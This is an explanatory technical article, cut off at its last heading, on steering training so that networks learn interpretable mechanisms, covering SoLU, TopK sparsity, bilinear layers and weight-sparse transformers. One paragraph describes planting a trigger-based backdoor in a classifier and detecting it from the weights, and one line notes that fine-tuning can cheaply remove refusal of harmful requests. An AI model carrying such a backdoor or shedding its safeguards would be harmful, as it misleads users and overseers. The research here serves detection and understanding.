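# Steering training towards interpretable, robust or fair circuits

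## How training decides which circuit a network learns

Steering training means changing how a neural network learns so that it ends up with one internal mechanism rather than another. It is needed because several mechanisms can often fit the same training data. Two networks may give the same answer to every training example but compute those answers differently and give different answers to new kinds of input. Standard training settles on one mechanism without regard to whether people can understand it (interpretability), whether it holds up on unfamiliar inputs (robustness) or whether it treats groups of people fairly (fairness). Researchers have tried to influence which mechanism a network learns through its design, its data, the details of the training procedure and further training of the finished model.

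### Weights, loss and the parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The neuron's output is called its activation. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and they start random. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

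The training procedure does not specify which mechanism a network should learn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position, known as the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions: for each position, a head spreads its attention over the tokens so far and copies across a mixture of what it finds there. Blocks of ordinary neurons, known as MLPs, then process each position separately. Every component adds its output to the stream, so the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

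$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out and see what difference it makes.

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a particular mixture of neurons). Barez and colleagues require the activation both to predict the property and to affect how the model responds to it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks much harder to interpret than if each neuron represented one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cats and cars.

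The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A toy model shows how this works. It compresses a list of features $x$ into a smaller set of neurons, $h = Wx$, and is trained to recover the list as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. With five features and two neurons, the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal, so some features interfere with each other. But if each feature is rarely present, two seldom occur together, and the ReLU can remove much of the small interference that remains. The network then gains more from storing extra features than it loses from the interference.

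A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable computation. An inductive bias is whatever makes training more likely to produce one circuit than others that fit the data equally well.

### Two rules for the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task in which the data cannot settle the mechanism. Small transformers read a string of round brackets and answer True or False. Write $o(j)$ for the number of opening brackets in the first $j$ symbols and $c(j)$ for the number of closing ones. Two rules matter for a string of length $n$:

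- Equal-Count answers True if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Nested answers True if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, draw each string as a path that steps up for an opening bracket and down for a closing one. Equal-Count requires only that the path end at its starting height. Nested also requires that it never go below that height.

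Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and the other half satisfy neither, so a network can reach a perfect score with either rule, and the loss doesn't favor one. The shortest string that separates them is `)(`. It satisfies Equal-Count because it has one bracket of each kind, but it fails Nested because $o(1) = 0$ and $c(1) = 1$ after the first symbol. Li and colleagues kept every string that satisfies Equal-Count but not Nested out of training and used 1,000 of them as a test. The table also includes a cruder rule, First-Symbol, which is True whenever the string starts with an opening bracket.

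| String | Type used in training? | Equal-Count | Nested | First-Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | True | True | True |
| `((()` | Yes | False | False | True |
| `)(` | No | True | False | False |
| `())(` | No | True | False | True |

They trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the initial weights, the order of the data and the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. All 270 scored at least 99 per cent on fresh strings of the training type, but their answers differed on the separating strings. Sixty-six models followed Equal-Count exactly. Twenty-eight gave the Nested answer at least 90 per cent of the time, though only three did so on every string. Eighteen used First-Symbol, a rule that would have failed on the training data. The other 158 fell in between, some close to one of the two main rules.

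The models cluster around distinct rules, and Li and colleagues read this as evidence that rule-following is categorical. But many models fall between the clusters. By their measure, only 53 per cent had settled stably near Equal-Count or Nested by the end of training.

Depth had a large effect. No one-layer model learned Nested, two-layer models tended to learn it, and three-layer models could learn either rule. Weight decay favoured Nested in two-layer models and Equal-Count in the others, which is evidence against any simple claim that regularisation picks "the simplest rule". Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, could change a model's score on the separating strings by more than 90 percentage points. LSTMs, which process a string one symbol at a time, gave the Nested answer more than 60 per cent of the time in every run, but they were also larger than the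 transformers.

Li and colleagues found a similar split outside the bracket task, in 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which the first-auxiliary rule turns into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?". The models divided between the two rules although they shared one design and differed essentially only in their random seeds.

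Why would training favour either solution when both reach zero loss? Wang and Murfet answer with singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. Picture the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, with each solution at the bottom of a basin. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how fast the basin's volume shrinks when the permitted excess loss $\epsilon$ is cut in half:

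$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{\text{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\text{vol}(\epsilon)}.$$

A solution with a low $\lambda$ sits in a wide basin, where many weights can change without raising the loss. If solutions A and B have equal loss on $n$ examples, the Bayesian log odds in favour of A are roughly $(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$. With a million examples and a difference of 1 in $\lambda$, the odds are about a million to one. Gradient descent follows a single path from a single starting point, unlike Bayesian sampling, and Wang and Murfet treat the match between the two as a hypothesis with some evidence. Still, $\lambda$ is a useful target, because changing the data changes its value for each solution.

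### Where to intervene

One training step fits on a line, and almost every symbol in it is something that a developer can change:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_w \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i; w_t),\, y_i\big) + \alpha R(w_t) \right].$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $f$ for the network, $(x_i, y_i)$ for an example and its answer, $\ell$ for the loss on one example, $R$ for an optional penalty of strength $\alpha$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size.

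- The architecture, $f$, limits which circuits the weights can form and how easily training finds them. Anyone who wanted Nested from the bracket transformers had to start with at least two layers.
- A penalty, $R$, puts a price on some property of the network, such as the size of its weights or the number that are not zero. When two circuits fit equally well, the penalty tips the balance towards the cheaper one.
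- The gradient, $g_t$, can change on its way to the weights. A developer might block it in part of the network for certain examples, so that only chosen neurons learn from them.
- The data are the most direct lever. Adding `)(` with the answer False would give Equal-Count a positive loss and break the tie. Examples on which both rules agree can matter too: Wang and Murfet shifted the share of models following each rule by retraining on bracket strings of that type.
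- The optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into steps, including the step size $\eta$. Larger or noisier steps may carry the weights out of a narrow basin and leave them in a wide one, and competing circuits may differ in the width of their basins.
- The objective, $\ell$ and the way training averages it, defines success. An average over all examples can forgive a shortcut that fails on a small group, while an objective built around the worst-off group makes the same shortcut expensive. A developer can also add a second target, such as reporting how many brackets are open at each position.
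- Fine-tuning changes the starting point. Training resumes from weights that already contain circuits, usually on a smaller, chosen dataset. This is cheap, but the old circuits may survive. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite work suggesting that current fine-tuning mostly makes shallow edits to what is already there, which would explain why further training can so cheaply undo a model's habit of refusing harmful requests.

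### From readable models to training dynamics

The wish for models that are readable by design is older than deep learning. Sharkey and colleagues trace it to decision trees in the 1980s and to generalised additive models, which give each input variable its own curve and add the curves. Anyone can inspect these models, but they are too weak for complex language tasks. Concept bottleneck models (2020) applied the idea to neural networks. The network must first predict a set of named concepts and then answer from those alone. If the set leaves out a useful concept, the network is less accurate.

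As networks grew, much of the effort went into explaining finished models, but researchers remained interested in designing interpretable ones, partly for safety. Bereska and Gavves credit a 2019 piece by Evan Hubinger with the idea of using deliberate design as a safety filter before training. Their review divides the field by timing. Intrinsic interpretability uses architecture and training to make networks easier to understand. Developmental interpretability studies how features and circuits form during training. Post-hoc interpretability examines the finished network. Steering draws on the first two, since a developer needs a way to change the outcome and some knowledge of when a circuit forms. Bereska and Gavves were cautious about the prospects in 2024, because forcing each neuron to carry a single feature had proved difficult and might stay impractical until far more computing power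 was available.

Sharkey and colleagues argued for training networks that are ready to take apart, because the standard tools for taking apart a finished model need a lot of compute to train and lose information. They conceded that many attempts to make activations readable had hurt performance and still let superposition back in. By April 2026, Gao, Meng and colleagues were more hopeful in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, pointing to sparse and modular designs that stay competitive with ordinary ones. But they name a drawback for every approach in their survey. Transparent mathematical functions are less expressive, alignment with human concepts can require extra labels, and strong sparsity can make training harder.

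Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the argument beyond interpretability. They object to a habit they call "fix it in post", in which developers train a model, find a fault and patch it without asking why it arose. They want a science of training dynamics instead, and propose to judge its progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties from its training set-up, then intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design a procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance.

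Developers can already forecast a model's loss from its size and computing budget, but they cannot yet forecast much else. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in a profession at the rate given in official employment statistics. Biderman and colleagues report that matching the training data to that rate is not enough, and that no known training method achieves it.

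Biderman and colleagues also answer several objections. They reply to engineers who favour trial and error that its lessons often fail to carry over to the next scale. They answer sceptics who think networks are too complex for theory by pointing to statistical theories of other random processes, such as those of genetics. Safety researchers raise a stronger objection, that harmful behaviour in deployed systems needs a remedy now, whatever its origin. Biderman and colleagues accept this and present their programme as an addition to such remedies. The bracket results favour their view that the training process deserves study, but also suggest that designing it will be harder. If a random seed can change the mechanism, one successful run is weak evidence for a training method, which has to be shown to make the intended mechanism more likely across many runs.

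### How to tell whether steering worked

A method for steering training should change the network's internal mechanism and change its behaviour on new kinds of input in the way expected from the new mechanism. Its benefits should also justify any loss in performance and any extra computation.

Behaviour is the easiest of these to measure, but it is poor evidence about the mechanism. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company quietly added words such as "female" to users' prompts, as Biderman and colleagues recount. The pictures became more varied, but the bias inside the model did not change. Scores can also mislead in subtler ways. First-Symbol gets about 55 per cent on the separating bracket strings, because about that share of them begin with a closing bracket. Some two- and three-layer models also passed through 55 per cent during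 training, but Li and colleagues checked the models' individual answers and found that these models were not using First-Symbol.

The mechanism must be tested separately, and the basic tool is ablation. A researcher runs the network, replaces one part's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes. A related method, activation patching, copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, the activation carried sufficient information for that answer. Ablation instead tests whether the network needs a part. When either of two parts can do a job, removing one may not change the output.

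Ablation also helps to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a described circuit matches what the full network computes. One check is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and compare the outputs with those of the intact network. A description that is easy to read can still fail this check.

Li and colleagues searched the bracket models for attention heads that track the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, which is the information that Nested requires. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96 per cent of those with such a head gave the Nested answer on most separating strings. The researchers then made every head spread its attention evenly, which erased the pattern. Models whose heads always attended to the offending positions became less Nested, as expected if those heads helped carry out the rule. Other models had heads whose target depended on the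 last bracket in the string. These models became more Nested, so their heads had been working against the rule even though the presence of such heads reliably predicted Nested answers.

The choice of inputs for an ablation matters just as much. On strings of the training type, the same intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on the separating strings. A researcher who tested only familiar inputs could have dismissed the heads as unimportant. Comparison networks are also necessary. Biderman and colleagues note that some interpretability tools produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights, so a readable result means little until researchers have run the same analysis on an ordinary network and an untrained one.

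To measure how much performance steering sacrifices, researchers should compare the steered network with an ordinary network of similar size trained on the same data. One useful measure is the amount of computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Sharkey and colleagues cite an example involving sparse autoencoders, which are applied after training and rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. When researchers put the rewritten activations back into GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million features, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing. By that standard, a steered network could lose a good deal of performance and still be a more accurate object to study than GPT-4 with rewritten activations. However, the original GPT-4 remains available for everyday use, whereas a steered network's lower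 performance affects every task it is used for.

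## Activation functions that give each neuron one meaning

The activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, affects whether features get their own neurons. A designer who wants monosemantic neurons can look for a function that reduces the benefit of superposition. But superposition lowers the loss, so discouraging it may make the network perform worse.

### What a network gains by sharing neurons

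Sharing a neuron between features is useful when the features are rare. Suppose that two unrelated features share a neuron and that each appears, independently, in 1 per cent of inputs. The neuron is then useful on about 2 per cent of inputs, while both features appear together in only one input in 10,000. When just one is present, later layers can use the activity of other neurons to help identify it. If each feature appeared in half of all inputs, both would be present in a quarter of them, and it would be worth using a separate neuron for each.

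*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with superposition as an approximate simulation of a larger network in which features don't have to share neurons. ReLU and similar functions act on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so superposition should be stronger there. Inside an MLP, a designer can strengthen this tendency to line up by making strongly active neurons suppress the others, by limiting how many are active at once, or by making the output grow faster than the input. Adding neurons also helps, since it reduces the need to share.

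### The softmax linear unit

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLPs with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \text{softmax}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Softmax turns a layer's activations into shares that add up to 1, and the largest activation gets by far the largest share. The table shows what happens to two patterns of eight activations. Both start with length 4 (the square root of the sum of the squares), but one has a single active neuron and the other has four.

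| Stage | One neuron active | Four neurons equally active |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), length 4 | (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), length 4 |
| After SoLU | 3.55, then seven zeros, length 3.55 | 0.44 four times, then four zeros, length 0.88 |
| After layer normalisation | 2.65, then −0.38 seven times, length 2.83 | 1 four times, then −1 four times, length 2.83 |

SoLU preserves 89 per cent of the concentrated pattern's length but only 22 per cent of the spread pattern's, so a feature has more effect on later layers if it has a neuron to itself.

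SoLU alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30–50 per cent smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. With this addition, SoLU models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

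To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, some of the researchers rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They took 60 neurons from each of 11 models: a SoLU model and an ordinary model at each of five sizes, and a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not SoLU. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages that activated it strongly. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the difference was smaller, with 33 per cent in the ordinary model and 42 per cent in the SoLU model. The model with normalisation alone fell about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU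 may not account for the whole gain.

### Hidden features and the problem with counting

The last row of the table shows what went wrong. After normalisation the two patterns have the same length again, because layer normalisation gives the same result whether its input is large or small. The denominator of the softmax scales every activation in the layer equally, so it cancels:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x}).$$

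Some neurons suppress others, which changes the activations that a researcher inspects before normalisation but not what the model computes. The steep function $x\,e^x$ remains and still favours large activations. Features spread over many neurons can survive as small activations, which normalisation then restores to full size.

Elhage and colleagues looked for such features by comparing activations before and after normalisation. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what hidden superposition would produce. It also suggests that the recovered performance came with some loss of interpretability, since the models improved once they could use superposition again.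 Elhage and colleagues still judged SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many more features than before, especially in the first MLP layer.

The share of readable neurons is therefore a poor measure of success. It can rise while other features become harder to find, and the raters saw only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to their paper that a neuron with one meaning at high activation may have several at lower activation, especially when designers optimise for a single meaning at high activation.

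A network with no special activation function can also do well on a test of strong activations while its neurons remain polysemantic. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons in unmodified language models with the features of transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained afterwards to imitate an MLP layer. Judged by their strongest activations, the neurons were about as monosemantic as the transcoder features, but their scores fell noticeably when the test drew examples from the full range of activation.

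### Toy models with equal loss and different neurons

The SoLU results did not settle whether a network needs polysemantic neurons to reach a low loss. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found cases in which it does not. They compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers and trained a small network with 1,024 neurons to recover the originals. Each feature was present in one input out of 64, so an average input contained eight features. Because the researchers had made the features, they could measure each neuron's response to every feature. They called a neuron monosemantic if more than 99.9 per cent of its total response came from a single feature.

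The learning rate greatly affected the number of monosemantic neurons but not the final loss. At the highest rate in one set of runs, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five more had two. Networks trained at low rates had many polysemantic neurons.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's summed input. A negative bias keeps the neuron inactive unless that input is strong, which filters out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases near −1. At that value no neuron fired and the gradient was zero, so they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them slowly towards zero until learning began. They turned the decay off for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with losses similar to the other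 networks'. A penalty on the size of activations worked about as well. These networks still had about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions.

Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons, but slightly lower loss once neurons outnumbered features. Large language models probably have far more features than neurons, so the most encouraging results come from the networks that resemble them least.

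They also depended on sparse inputs. Monosemanticity began to decline when an average input contained about 16 features, a quarter of the 64 input dimensions, and had almost disappeared at about 128. With so many features present, the 64 numbers no longer contain enough information to recover them exactly. The recipe was also less reliable on the harder task of computing absolute values, where a negative starting bias also needed slower weight decay or a higher learning rate.

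### Setting most activations to zero

These 2022 experiments showed that small changes could alter what neurons represent, but SoLU only shrank the unwanted activations. Many later designs set them to exactly zero, so normalisation cannot scale them back up. The usual method, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. TopK limits how many neurons are active for each input, whereas weight sparsity removes connections permanently.

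Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied TopK to the hidden state of every layer except the last two. Each of these layers kept 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 activations, with the limit phased in over the first fifth of training. Individual neurons responded to a narrower range of tokens than in ordinary models, and the researchers could follow a neuron for the concept "work" as it formed during training. But in the largest model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64 to 33 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that TopK does not materially degrade performance.

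How much the limit harms the model depends partly on where it is applied. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) applied TopK only inside the MLPs, which they made much wider, and not to the residual stream. Their main model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, and at most eight neurons per layer are active for any token. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Half of the passages did not activate the neuron, and the others included weaker activations as well as strong ones, which makes this a better test than the SoLU ratings. Guessing would score 0.5.

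| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |

Most of the gain came from sparsity, since width alone helped little. The price was size: the sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons to reach the same loss. Among models that already used TopK, the trade was milder. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss as

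$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream. By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to hold the loss steady.

The sparse model's circuits were small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to preserve 95 per cent of that probability when the researchers set all the other MLP neurons to zero. Removing those eleven cut the probability to a fifth. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to preserve 95 per cent.

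Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the process to watch superposition appear, training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. For example, one neuron combined the signals for body parts, verbs after "they", words after "together" and expressions of time. This supports the view that polysemantic neurons are compressed versions of simpler ones, at least in a small model trained on children's stories.

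Sparse activation can improve performance for a given amount of computing. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) built layers in which a gating network selects a few neurons from a very large pool, and the selected neurons apply no activation function. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, these layers achieved lower perplexity than ordinary MLPs trained with the same computing budget. Adding ReLU to the selected neurons worsened perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1. There is much less evidence on interpretability. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Schug found that similar words, such as characters' names, activated similar groups of neurons, but did not test whether each neuron had a single meaning. Gao and colleagues caution that sparse features can remain polysemantic, and note that most interpretable designs have been tried only at small or moderate scale.

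### Bilinear layers

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed a different response to superposition, which was to make the layer's computation easier to analyse even if its neurons stay polysemantic. A bilinear layer has no activation function of the usual kind. It multiplies two weighted sums of the input, so that each output is

$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top B_a x,$$

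where the matrix $B_a$ lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. A researcher can break this matrix into independent directions, called eigenvectors, using the weights alone.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this method to find a circuit for negation in a six-layer language model. In simplified form, let $n$ measure the presence of a word such as "not" and $s$ the model's leaning towards a negative word such as "bad". The circuit needs an output that is large only when both are present, and their product provides it:

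$$ns = \tfrac{1}{4}(n+s)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(n-s)^2.$$

The two squares cancel if either is absent, but if both are present, the first square dominates and the model shifts towards positive words such as "good". The real circuit also had one large positive and one large negative component. Together, they had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation.

Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, and they relied on sparse autoencoders to identify the input and output features. They also warn that an eigenvector may have more than one meaning. Bilinear models reached the same loss as models with a standard gated activation when trained for the same time, and a marginally worse loss when trained on the same amount of data.

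Dooms and Gauderis extended the approach to deeper networks with competitive accuracy in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025). Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues used it in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) to compare whole networks without running them on data. They trained an image classifier to read house numbers, then added a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change because the rule had no effect there, but comparing the weights detected it and traced it to the output for 9. Their language test used only a two-layer transformer.

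The comparison requires bilinear layers throughout, so it cannot be applied directly to existing language models. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) presents evidence that a little fine-tuning can make a pretrained model's MLPs bilinear, with a loss close to that expected if they had been bilinear from the start of training. The attention layers would still have to change, because standard attention uses softmax.

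## Training with most connections set to zero

Activation functions such as SoLU and TopK change how strongly neurons respond or how many respond at once, but each neuron still has a weight for every channel (one number) in the residual stream. Tracing a computation therefore means following thousands of connections into and out of each neuron. Weight sparsity removes most of these connections. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, a concept that occupies many channels uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere. Training should then favour solutions that keep each concept in one place.

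Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, most with eight layers and 2,048 channels, on Python code written by other language models. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

### How the weights become zero

Each training step begins normally. The optimiser AdamW keeps running averages of every weight's gradient and squared gradient, uses them to set the size of that weight's step, and applies weight decay. The algorithm then looks at each weight matrix separately, keeps the $k_t$ weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero:

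$$\tilde{W} = \text{AdamW}(W_t, g_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = \text{Top}_{k_t}(\tilde{W}).$$

Suppose a matrix has four weights, of which two may be nonzero, and they start at (0.80, −0.02, 0, 0). An AdamW update changes them to (0.79, −0.01, 0.005, −0.03). Setting all but the two largest in magnitude to zero leaves (0.79, 0, 0, −0.03), so the fourth connection replaces the second. A connection at zero can return because it still receives a gradient, but only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than a connection already in use.

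Training starts with dense matrices. The number of nonzero weights allowed, $k_t$, falls linearly to its target over the first half of training, so about half the weights remain after a quarter of the run. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues extended the decline over the first 80 per cent. Sparser networks needed larger learning rates, so they multiplied the learning rate by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. Without this correction, the gradual decline brought no benefit. They also kept at least four nonzero weights in each neuron, which reduced the number of neurons that never became active.

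The limit applies to biases and token embeddings as well as the main matrices. The only exception is a dense table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

This method sets a hard limit on the number of nonzero connections. Gao and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the loss, based on a smooth estimate of the L0 norm. In a small language-modelling test, the penalty gave slightly higher loss than the hard limit at every level of sparsity.

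The models' activations are also mildly sparse. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back, only the largest quarter of values by magnitude stay nonzero. Some activation sparsity made circuits smaller for a given loss, but too much worsened the trade-off between circuit size and loss.

### Pruning the model to a single task

Even a sparse model contains far more connections than one behaviour needs. To find the relevant ones, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, so that it continues with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

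A circuit here is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or one point at which a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These nodes are much smaller than the whole attention heads that many circuit studies use.

The pruning algorithm leaves the model's weights alone and trains a number $\tau_i$ for each node, which switches the node on or off:

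$$x_i \mapsto m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the pretraining data, so switching a node off mean-ablates it, replacing its activation with that average. The algorithm minimises the task loss plus a penalty for every node that stays on. A switch has no useful gradient because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The same switches apply to every prompt and every position, so the nodes left on have to work for the task as a whole.

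A search then finds the smallest number of nodes needed to reach a task loss of 0.15, which means the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Gao and colleagues also rescale the circuit's output scores at this stage, but they are unsure whether doing so is principled.

### What sparsity buys and what it costs

Pruned circuits in a sparse model were, on average across tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task. By these tests, the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

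For a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons and channels, so each neuron has fewer of them. Longer training also lowered the pretraining loss, but it generally made the pruned circuits larger.

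Gao and colleagues could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

The amount of computation required is a greater obstacle. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. Modern graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for this purpose, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. The fast units are poorly suited to matrices with scattered nonzero weights. The gradient calculation is also still dense, because any connection set to zero might become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues see room for better software but expect that such networks will never be as efficient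 as dense ones.

### Two circuits traced by hand

Small circuits are not always understandable, so the researchers spent about a day on each of three, which they chose because they looked simple. The clearest is the circuit that closes quotation marks. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the token that opens the string. One is a quote detector, which is positive for single and double quotation marks alike. The other is a type classifier, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
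2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key, the signal that determines how much attention a position receives. It uses the classifier as its value, the information that it copies.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant. Multiplied by the keys, it gives the opening quotation mark nearly all the attention.
4. The head copies the classifier's value to the final position. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

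If $q$ is the query and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, the last two steps amount to

$$\sum_j \text{softmax}_j(q k_j)\, v_j \approx v_{\text{quote}}.$$

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes had a single meaning across all the pretraining data.

The bracket circuit comes from a different sparse model and shows what such an explanation can do. The task is to finish a Python list with `]` if the list is flat or `]]` if it is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets, and an attention head then spreads its attention evenly over the text so far. The head's output is therefore an average:

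$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

A second head turns the signal into a yes-or-no answer. If the signal is above a threshold, the model writes `]]`.

An average is a poor way to count, because its value depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One opening bracket among ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model tells the two cases apart. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. When the researchers tested long lists, the full, unpruned model made this mistake, and dense models of similar ability also failed. The circuit also implied that the model could treat a flat list as nested, and a comment containing unmatched opening brackets did make it close a flat list with `]]`.

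These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size because they concern the whole model's behaviour on inputs not used in the pruning. To reach the explanation, the researchers still had to manually remove components that seemed redundant and rescale two nodes to compensate, a step they warn can hide superposition. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the description have another 1,217. A researcher who did not know the task in advance would probably have struggled to find this circuit.

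### Does pruning find the circuit that the model uses?

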